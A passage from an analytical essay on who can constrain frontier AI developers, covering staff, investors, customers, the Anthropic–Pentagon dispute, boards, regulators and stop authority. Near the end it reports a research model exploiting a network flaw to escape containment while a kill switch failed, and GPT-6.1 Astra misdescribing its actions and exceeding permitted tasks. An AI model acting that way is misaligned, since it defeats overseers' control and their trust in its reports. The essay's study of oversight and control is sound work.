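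Outside evaluators also need insiders, because an evaluator who arrives for a few months has to learn from somebody which records to ask for. Wang, Balesni and Korbak had been central to OpenAI's work with outside safety groups, and two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

But Hirschman warned that the more harm an organisation can do, the easier it is for its members to believe that they must stay to prevent something worse. They may therefore find it hardest to leave when leaving would matter most. Staff can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them leave. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, encouraged people who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying" when she announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. A pledge by several hundred researchers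 to resign if their employer broke a named commitment would be closer to the 2023 letter than anything staff did publicly in 2026 was. The pledge would be much more credible if another employer had promised the researchers jobs.

### Whose interests do staff represent?

The public didn't elect these researchers and can't replace them if they get something wrong. They are unusually well paid, and many own shares in the companies they criticise. It is also unclear whether they speak for their colleagues. Wang estimated that the roughly 1,400 people who had signed the July petition by the autumn made up 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees. The rest may have disagreed, worried about their careers or not read the email.

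Staff interests overlap with the public's more on some questions than on others. Researchers are as vulnerable to a pandemic as anyone else, so they have good reason to care about catastrophic risk. They have less reason to care about the other effects of an AI slowdown, such as medical treatments arriving later or clerks keeping their jobs for another two years. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, their own shares were at stake.

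A resignation that costs the researcher money is better evidence of sincerity than a letter that protects the value of its signatories' shares, although a sincere person can still be mistaken. Staff have a stronger claim to be heard as witnesses than as representatives. If an engineer reports that a company skipped a test, the report's value depends on whether it is true, not on whether the engineer is typical of the public or even of the company.

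## Investors, suppliers and customers: withholding money

Frontier developers spend money faster than almost any other companies, and investors and customers can withhold it. An investor who objects to something a developer is doing can refuse to provide new money, sell its shares, or vote them against the management, and a customer can stop buying.

| Action | What the developer loses | How it could reach the safety programme |
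|---|---|---|
| Refusing new money | Cash it was counting on | Managers who are short of cash have to cut something |
| Selling shares | Nothing directly, because another investor pays the seller | A lower share price hurts staff who own shares and makes later fundraising harder |
| Voting shares | Nothing | A majority could replace directors or press for a policy |
| Cancelling purchases | Revenue, usually from the end of the contract | As with refused money, but more gradually |

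If a fund refuses to invest because it thinks a developer tests too little, the developer has less money for everything, and its managers might respond by testing even less. The fund would probably do better to offer the money on condition that the developer spends some of it on testing. Frooman called this a usage strategy, and it works only while the developer still wants the money.

### Refusing new money

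According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI set out in September 2026 to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, so it cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and moved its expected stock market listing to the first half of 2027. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reports that OpenAI had raised only $11 billion by early December and was on course to burn $45 billion in cash during the year.

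On 3 December Brockman told staff that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months because, he said, OpenAI was going to be a public company and its business figures would face more scrutiny. The reports describe this as an instruction about revenue, and it may not apply to safety work. But alignment research can take years and usually produces nothing to sell, so it would fare badly if managers applied the same test to it. Investors could have this effect without asking for less safety research.

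Anthropic is in a much stronger position. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It then raised more than $100 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. Investors who refuse it money next year will therefore have little immediate effect. They had more leverage before the listing, when they could still have asked for something in return for their money.

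### Selling shares

Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.91, but *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that those trades were between investors and didn't change how much the company had raised. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold a large stake in Anthropic in 2024, the proceeds went towards paying FTX's creditors, and Anthropic's budget stayed the same.

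Large shareholders can't sell quickly. Most pre-listing shareholders have agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% may have to wait a year.

A falling share price can still influence safety decisions through the people who make them. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, so a 10% fall would cost them about $23 billion on paper. Roberto Tallarita, co-author of the critique of corporate promises to stakeholders, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust in a dispute over delaying a model.

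On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later he announced the six-week training delay, which is mild evidence that he meant it. But the October filing had mentioned a delay, so the announcement shouldn't have surprised investors who read the filing before buying. The company had also warned them of much worse: nearly a third of the 335-page filing was about risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

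### Voting against the founders

People who buy Anthropic shares get votes, but too few to outvote the co-founders on general matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven co-founders jointly control one special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on these matters. Founders also control most of the votes at Meta and at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

Insiders hold almost all of Alphabet's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. At the company's annual meeting in June 2026, all ten shareholder proposals failed, including four about AI. Alphabet doesn't publish votes by class of share, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how the other shareholders voted by assuming that every Class B vote went against the proposals.

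| Proposal at Alphabet | Votes for | Votes against | Support | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 1,511 million | 10,807 million | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 1,146 million | 11,180 million | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 461 million | 11,863 million | 3.7% | 11.5% |
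| Report on water use in AI development | 185 million | 12,131 million | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| One vote per share | 3,847 million | 8,503 million | 31.1% | 95.9% |

The founders' votes decided the last of these, but all four AI proposals would have failed even without those votes. The AI proposals also had little to do with catastrophic risk. The most relevant was the one on board oversight, and nearly nine in ten outside votes went against it.

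AI proposals did badly elsewhere too. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting, found that average support for them at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Shareholder proposals of all kinds at large US companies averaged 24% support, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026). Founder control can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon has no ten-vote shares and its best-supported AI proposal, on how data centres would affect its greenhouse gas targets, still got only 18.4%. Glass Lewis thinks shareholders are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution.

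Some shareholder proposals no longer reach a vote. US companies used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission whether they could leave a proposal off the ballot, but the staff largely stopped reviewing these requests for the 2026 season. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals that year, and shareholders voted on none of them. In 2025, shareholders voted on four of the twelve it tried to exclude.

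A proposal can occasionally influence a company without passing. Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and later cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight. But the company may have had other reasons for setting it up, and the committee met only once that year. Even a majority vote might not have achieved more, since most US shareholder proposals are only requests.

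### Computing contracts and the cost of delay

Frontier developers rent much of their computing capacity years in advance. Anthropic has committed roughly $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. Under two of its largest contracts, it must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and expects to owe SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

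A six-week delay in training a new model would cost Anthropic whatever revenue it would have earned from having the model sooner. This excludes the roughly $4.3 billion due for six weeks of the SpaceX contract, which Anthropic owes whether or not it trains the model. It can use the chips for other work in the meantime, such as answering customers' questions or testing the models it already has.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. That was up 47% from the previous quarter, or about 3% a week. A rough upper estimate of the loss assumes that the delay stops this growth completely for six weeks. Anthropic would then lose about $0.9 billion in revenue over that period, and more afterwards because it would resume growing from a lower level. A delay to training probably wouldn't stop growth, since customers can go on buying more of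 the existing models. Anthropic has over $130 billion in cash, so it could afford the loss either way.

Long contracts matter more when delays are repeated or growth slows for another reason. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments within 12 months, or about $1.3 billion a week. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. Slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and at risk of defaulting on its financing agreements. A developer that has borrowed money and rented computing capacity on the assumption of rapid growth can still pause for six weeks, but might not survive a year-long pause.

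### Suppliers that own shares

Several companies that supply Anthropic also own part of it. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Amazon and Google each have stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Zinner reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money to help pay for that equipment, and has now bought about $1 billion of its shares.

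A supplier that is also a shareholder has more ways to pressure a developer, but it would hurt itself by using them. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's access to computing power, it would damage its own investment and lose the biggest user of its Trainium chips. In Emerson's terms, the two companies depend heavily on each other, so neither has an obvious power advantage.

A supplier that owns shares in an AI developer has reasons to want the developer to grow fast, since it sells more chips and its shares rise in value. It would lose money on those shares if a disaster ruined the developer, but also if customers moved to a faster rival. Some suppliers also compete with the developers they supply. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell their own AI models, and SpaceX develops Grok. These companies could in principle refuse to rent computing power to a developer that hadn't completed its safety tests,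 and they would then find it awkward to demand less of their own models.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute over military use of Claude is the best-documented case of a customer trying to change a frontier developer's rules. In summer 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic and several rivals contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic was the first of these companies to work with classified information, through a supply deal with Amazon.

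By December, Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over terms. According to *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026), the Pentagon wanted AI companies to make their technology available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's involvement. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to remove these restrictions, and Amodei refused.

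On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth threatened to designate the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He said every government contractor would then have to stop using Claude in any part of its business. Anthropic replied that he had no authority over contractors' work outside defence contracts. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work the same day. Sam Altman said it also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it is hard to tell how much the Pentagon gained on these two points by changing supplier.

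The Pentagon made the designation official in March, and it mattered far more than the contract. Reuters' *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026) reported that Anthropic's sales were running at about $19 billion a year, so even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, that would have been only about 1% of sales. But businesses accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and many large businesses also work for the government. By threatening those customers, the Pentagon could put at risk many times the revenue it provided itself. This was an indirect withholding strategy like the Earth Island Institute's against StarKist, except that the Pentagon could use the law to make others join in.

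### What investors, users and staff wanted

Anthropic's investors mostly wanted the dispute to end. Reuters reported that the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were in contact with Anthropic's executives and were discussing possible solutions with other investors, and that some investors were also approaching people they knew in the administration. The investors were mainly trying to prevent a ban that covered all Pentagon contractors. Some were frustrated with Amodei for antagonising officials, and one person described the trouble as "an ego and diplomacy problem".

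Anthropic's investors said very little in public. Albergotti reported that the dispute came up when Hegseth met Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side. Amazon may have been concerned about its own government business, but there are less self-interested explanations for the general silence. One investor feared that speaking up would inflame the situation, and another said Anthropic had asked them to stay quiet. A trade association whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI objected in a letter to the use of such a designation in a procurement dispute, but the letter didn't name Anthropic.

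Consumers were much more enthusiastic, and on Monday 2 March Claude was the most-downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei could no longer be seen to give in, because doing so would alienate employees and the consumers who had come to Anthropic over his position. This suggests that consumers and staff influenced the company partly by changing what its investors thought was possible.

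| Party | What it wanted | What it could withhold | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Claude for all lawful uses | Its own contract, and contractors' business | Designated Anthropic a risk and moved its work elsewhere |
| Investors | A settlement that protected business sales | Future investment | Mediated in private and mostly kept quiet in public |
| Consumers who supported Anthropic | The restrictions to stay | Their custom | Downloaded Claude |
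| Staff who supported the restrictions | The restrictions to stay | Their labour | Made it costlier for Amodei to give in |

Even the parties that wanted Anthropic to prosper disagreed about whether it should compromise, so asking only what "stakeholders" wanted would give no useful answer here.

### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon argued that the restrictions were unnecessary because the uses Anthropic wanted to ban were already illegal. This is doubtful for autonomous weapons, since the main US limits on them are in a Defense Department directive that the department can rewrite. The argument also doesn't explain why the Pentagon was so determined to remove the restrictions, since repeating existing legal limits in a contract should have made little difference to it.

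The Pentagon had a better argument about control. Elected officials and the law govern what the armed forces may do, and Amodei is not an elected official. A military that plans around a model also needs to know that the supplier won't withdraw support partway through a lawful operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a more practical version of this argument on CNBC in November, when he said Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, the work that companies in the Pentagon's supply chain do (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

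Anthropic argued that it couldn't "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms, and that the designation punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety. A supplier is normally free to decide what it will sell, and a buyer is free to go elsewhere. The argument about control gives the Pentagon a good reason to find another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop other companies from using Claude in defence work.

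### The court rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of them as illegal and unconstitutional retaliation. She agreed that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", but found no legal basis for its broader measures (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not suggest that it feared sabotage.

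On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude once it was in use. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited cases in which Claude had supposedly refused the government's requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. It rejected the argument that the statute required malicious intent, and Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

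Any AI company trains its own models and can usually update them, so part of this reasoning would apply equally to OpenAI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and read the statute more narrowly. She thought it covered suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data from it, and that its history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "supply-chain risk".

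Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its Pentagon case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). A think tank aligned with Trump then urged the court to refuse, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). The government also opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Anthropic had already warned investors in its prospectus of "political backlash" over its position on safety (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026).

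### What the Pentagon achieved

The Pentagon didn't get Claude on the terms it wanted, but it became much less dependent on Anthropic. Even after the talks collapsed, it had used the company's models to support operations in the Iran war. By September, according to Constantin, it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Anthropic's leverage over the Pentagon therefore lasted several months at most.

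Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports. The company is suing over its losses, so it has a reason to estimate them generously. Its sales nevertheless grew very fast, from an annualised $19 billion in early March to about $68 billion in the third quarter. The designation may still have slowed that growth, and a smaller developer might not have survived it.

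The dispute was about what customers may do with a model, and it didn't directly affect how Anthropic tests for dangerous capabilities. A presidential memo in June may have affected safety work more. It prohibits AI suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves first. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in such a model might have to wait for permission to fix it.

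### Consumer boycotts and business contracts

Consumers had also protested by leaving OpenAI. The QuitGPT campaign over Brockman's donations was already under way, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon gave people another reason to cancel. TechCrunch reported that, by the analytics firm Sensor Tower's estimate, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in one day after the agreement, to about four times the previous day's number. But few people remove a popular app on an ordinary day, and removing one doesn't cancel a subscription.

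The financial effect was probably small. If a million people each cancelled a subscription of $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year by September, so the loss would be about 0.5%. OpenAI's sales grew quickly in the third quarter despite the boycott, then stopped growing in the autumn. NTV, citing The Wall Street Journal, attributes much of this slowdown to disappointing interest in GPT-6.2. If that is right, OpenAI lost more revenue to weak demand for the model than to the boycott.

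Business customers have more money to withhold than individual subscribers. They already supplied most of Anthropic's revenue, and Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that they now supply most of OpenAI's too, up from 30%. A single company with a $240 million contract could do as much financial damage as the million subscribers, without having to persuade anyone else to join. It could also ask to see test results before renewing.

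Business customers want a narrower range of safety work than the public needs. A bank has good reason to ask whether a model will leak its clients' data or make unauthorised payments. It has much less reason to pay extra for tests of whether the model could help make a virus, because nearly all of that harm would fall on other people. A developer that listened only to its largest customers might therefore become very good at preventing some failures while neglecting the most dangerous ones.

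Consumers can still have some influence if their protest sways people who matter more to the company. Claude's popularity in March helped persuade investors that Amodei couldn't retreat, and it may also have helped Anthropic recruit. However, many of these consumers were choosing between two companies that both said they had ruled out the same military uses. They could see that Anthropic had defied the Pentagon, but most couldn't have compared the two contracts.

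### When outside safety work loses a funder

Evaluators and researchers outside the developers have few customers and no shareholders, so somebody else has to cover their costs. Many nonprofits in the field have relied on a small number of very rich donors.

Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It gives mainly through a grant-maker called Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in December 2024 that Good Ventures supplied over half of the field's philanthropic funding. He also reported that it had stopped funding several kinds of work, including some right-leaning think tanks and research on whether AI systems might be sentient. The foundation continued to support the field as a whole, but organisations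 in those areas had to find other donors.

The FTX Future Fund disappeared much more suddenly. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and colleagues set it up in early 2022, and it soon became an important funder of AI safety. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's entire team resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its promised grants. Money already paid out was also at risk, and FTX's bankruptcy managers later investigated $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received.

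How long a nonprofit can survive such a loss depends on its reserves and on how much the funder supplied. If a nonprofit with six months of spending saved loses a donor who supplied half its income, its savings will cover the gap for 12 months. If the donor supplied 80%, they will last seven and a half months. Some staff will probably leave before the savings run out. When a donor who supports much of a field withdraws, many organisations also look for a replacement at the same time, and they approach the same few people.

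Governments can usually outspend private donors, and their institutes may be able to use classified information, but a change of policy can redirect the work even if the money keeps coming. In 2025 the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names and put more emphasis on national security, though they continued to test frontier models. Research on bioweapons and cyberattacks fits that emphasis, but a government might be less willing to fund research on dangers it considers speculative.

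The next large source of money could be Anthropic's founders. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Each now has a stake worth more than $20 billion, so the pledges come to at least $112 billion. If only 1% of that went to AI safety each year, it would provide more than $1.1 billion, far more than philanthropists have been giving. But it would also make many of the people who scrutinise Anthropic dependent on its share price and on the goodwill of those who run it. The founders could reduce this dependence by selling shares when they are allowed to and giving evaluators several years' funding at once, through a grant-maker that the founders don't control.

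## Formal vetoes: boards, regulators and courts

A developer with enough cash can refuse an investor or a large customer, but not a body whose consent its own rules or the law require. The political scientist George Tsebelis set out the standard account of this kind of power in *Veto Players* (2002). He defined veto players as those whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo, such as the House, the Senate and the president in the United States. He argued that a country whose veto players want very different things will mostly keep its existing policies.

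The same reasoning applies to a company. Suppose a developer's rules require 10 weeks of testing before a release. Management would like 4 weeks and a safety board would like 12, and both must consent to any change. Each prefers whatever is closer to its own ideal. If management proposes 8 weeks, the board refuses, because 8 is further from 12 than 10 is. If the board proposes 12, management refuses, so the rule stays at 10. But if the rule had started at 20 weeks, both would have accepted any figure between 4 and 20. The two vetoes protect the rule only while management and the board want to move it in opposite directions.

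If a finance committee that prefers 4 weeks must also consent, nothing changes, because management already refuses everything the committee would refuse. A committee that wanted 7 weeks would make no difference either, since its ideal lies between those of the other two. Tsebelis called this absorption. Two bodies with the same preferences count as one veto player, so an organisation chart can show more checks than there really are.

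### Which change the veto blocks

A veto keeps things as they are, so its effect on safety depends on what happens by default.

| Decision | What happens without agreement | What a veto achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Release a finished model | The model stays unreleased | Prevents the release |
| Weaken a safety rule | The rule stands | Protects the rule |
| Strengthen a safety rule | The rule stands | Prevents the improvement |
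| Continue a training run | The run continues | Nothing |

Most of the powers boards and governments now hold over frontier developers concern model releases. These powers are weaker if management can rewrite the safety rules beforehand, because a veto holder has less reason to object to a model that has passed an easier test. Vetoes over changes to the rules are rarer. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to drop its commitment to pause.

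A training run continues unless somebody intervenes, so somebody needs stop authority, the recognised right of a named person or body to halt a training run, a release or a running system. A developer can turn this into a veto by reversing the default. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A run would then end unless somebody accepted the documents. The company said it was still working towards fully rigorous documents of this kind.

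### What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had the power to block it, according to Obsolete, a journalist's newsletter on the AI industry. In Delaware the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

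The two officials negotiated changes to the deal instead of blocking it, and in October 2025 both agreed not to object to the revised plan. Under that plan, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a new public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). In effect, the officials gave up a veto over one transaction in exchange for conditions on the company's later conduct.

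The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI contains three main safeguards. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. This partly protects against management rewriting the rules, because the committee can refuse a model that the new rules would allow.

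The memorandum also requires the company to get the Foundation's written approval before changing its stated mission or corporate governance guidelines. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the mission or a significant loss of its own rights. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto the decision.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework isn't on the list of documents that need the Foundation's written approval. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. The committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and that right may well cover a new framework. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that campaigned against the original plan, points out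 that the document defining the committee's powers isn't public.

### The same people on two boards

When the deal closed, the OpenAI Foundation's board and the company's board had the same members except for Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee and sat only on the Foundation's board. Both attorneys general wanted a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board to be appointed within a year. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and government adviser. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

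OpenAI therefore met the requirement. California's text refers to "one current" director, which might mean somebody already on the board in 2025, but even the OpenAI Report Card, which is critical of OpenAI, accepts that Christiano's appointment was enough, while objecting that it was the bare minimum. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors now sit only on its board. The other nine sit on both boards, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, two bank chief executives who joined in July.

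Under Tsebelis's rule, the Foundation's right to dismiss the company's directors adds little, because most of the people exercising it also sit on the company's board and would be judging themselves. If they follow their duty to consider only the mission, the company's board would reach the right decision without supervision. But if the share price influences them on that board, it will probably influence them on the Foundation's board too. Not For Private Gain adds that the Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold in 15 years, which gives even a Foundation director who isn't on the company's board a reason to favour speed.

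Other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares in 2025, so if every share carried one vote, the others would have needed about 90% of the remaining 74%. That percentage falls as OpenAI issues new shares and the Foundation's stake shrinks. With the Foundation at 15%, they would need about 78% of the other votes.

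The safety committee is a better candidate for a separate veto player, now that Christiano has joined Kolter on it. It has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. On joining, Christiano wrote that he saw a significant near-term risk of a catastrophic loss of control, and that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on course to reduce it to an acceptable level. His preferences differ from those of an ordinary company director. But if the committee decides by majority, he and Kolter can carry a vote together only if the committee has three members or fewer. Not For Private Gain also casts doubt on whether part-time directors can oversee thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own.

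### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to solve the problem of overlapping boards with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the company's 2023 description, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The trust can veto the choice of outside reviewers, but this power is narrow. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases. Trustees who opposed a release would have to persuade the directors to overrule that decision, and the model might be on sale before they succeeded.

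In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the trust might be weaker still. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it hadn't published the threshold. If the co-founders' special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, counts in such a vote, outside investors can't reach a supermajority without the co-founders. The trust would then be fairly safe from impatient investors, but less safe if the co-founders turned against it.

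The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way companies with a social purpose slide towards profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) argues that unusual boards and trusts are unlikely to prevent this by themselves, because the people who supply a developer's money and labour can push it back towards commercial goals. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when staff and Microsoft defeated a board with full legal authority, supports the argument. But the article appeared before the October 2025 agreements, which let two state officials enforce duties that the directors might otherwise neglect.

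### Whether anyone uses the stops

OpenAI halted work over safety several times in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold afterwards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any of its development over safety. Anthropic told Axios that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

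OpenAI paused less than its framework seemed to require. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) had quoted the rule that once a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Some training of Astra still continued in August under stricter security. OpenAI could reply that the rule required it only to specify the safeguards, which it had begun to do. OpenAI was interpreting its own stopping rule, and the dispute shows why it matters who does so.

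On 20 September a research model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company's kill switch also failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A board vote could not have stopped the model if the switch it relied on didn't work. OpenAI has since built a central system, the Control Room, that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to supply its own off switch.

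The clearest case of a blocked release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model misdescribed what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The timing was awkward for OpenAI because it was about to hold its annual developer conference and Anthropic released a new model the same day (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*).

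These stops are good evidence that OpenAI's management will sometimes halt a project, but much weaker evidence about the safety committee's veto, because none of these accounts attributes any of the decisions to the committee. The committee may still have had some influence, since managers who expect it to refuse a model have a reason to shelve the model before asking. This influence would leave no record, so outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a veto that the committee would never use.

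### A supervisor with the power to stop

In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". They propose that each developer publish how often it has used or tested its own. They also want a count of decisions that changed after somebody challenged them, which they consider more informative than the number of stops. A developer that often stops projects may have careful supervisors, or it may have started too many bad projects.

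One proposal would make a named person responsible for each consequential decision, such as a release or the choice of which tests to run. It would also require a written record, made before anyone acted on the decision, of who supplied the evidence, who objected and whether the developer could still reverse course.

The paper proposes an independent supervisor inside each developer with the power to halt actions on a short published list. It suggests that the list include starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a contained environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive and would be financed from a fund that all participating developers contribute to.

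The last measure is to publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The paper is concerned with developers that start the next model while serious questions about the last one remain open, though it doesn't claim that checking must take less time than building. Each developer would therefore say in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step. OpenAI took about two months to understand the first signs of the Hugging Face breach, long enough for a developer to build a good deal.

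A developer could publish its named decision makers and its two times on its own, but it would need a contract to give a supervisor the power to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on fifty older examples, including bank supervision and the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line. They concede that these are principles rather than proof, and disclose that three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review.

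The embedded evaluators that OpenAI admitted in November fall well short of this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but the announced terms don't give METR or the other three organisations the power to halt the run. Their power to publish is also limited. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal, whereas a bank supervisor in the same position could order the bank to act.

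### Who would hold the veto?

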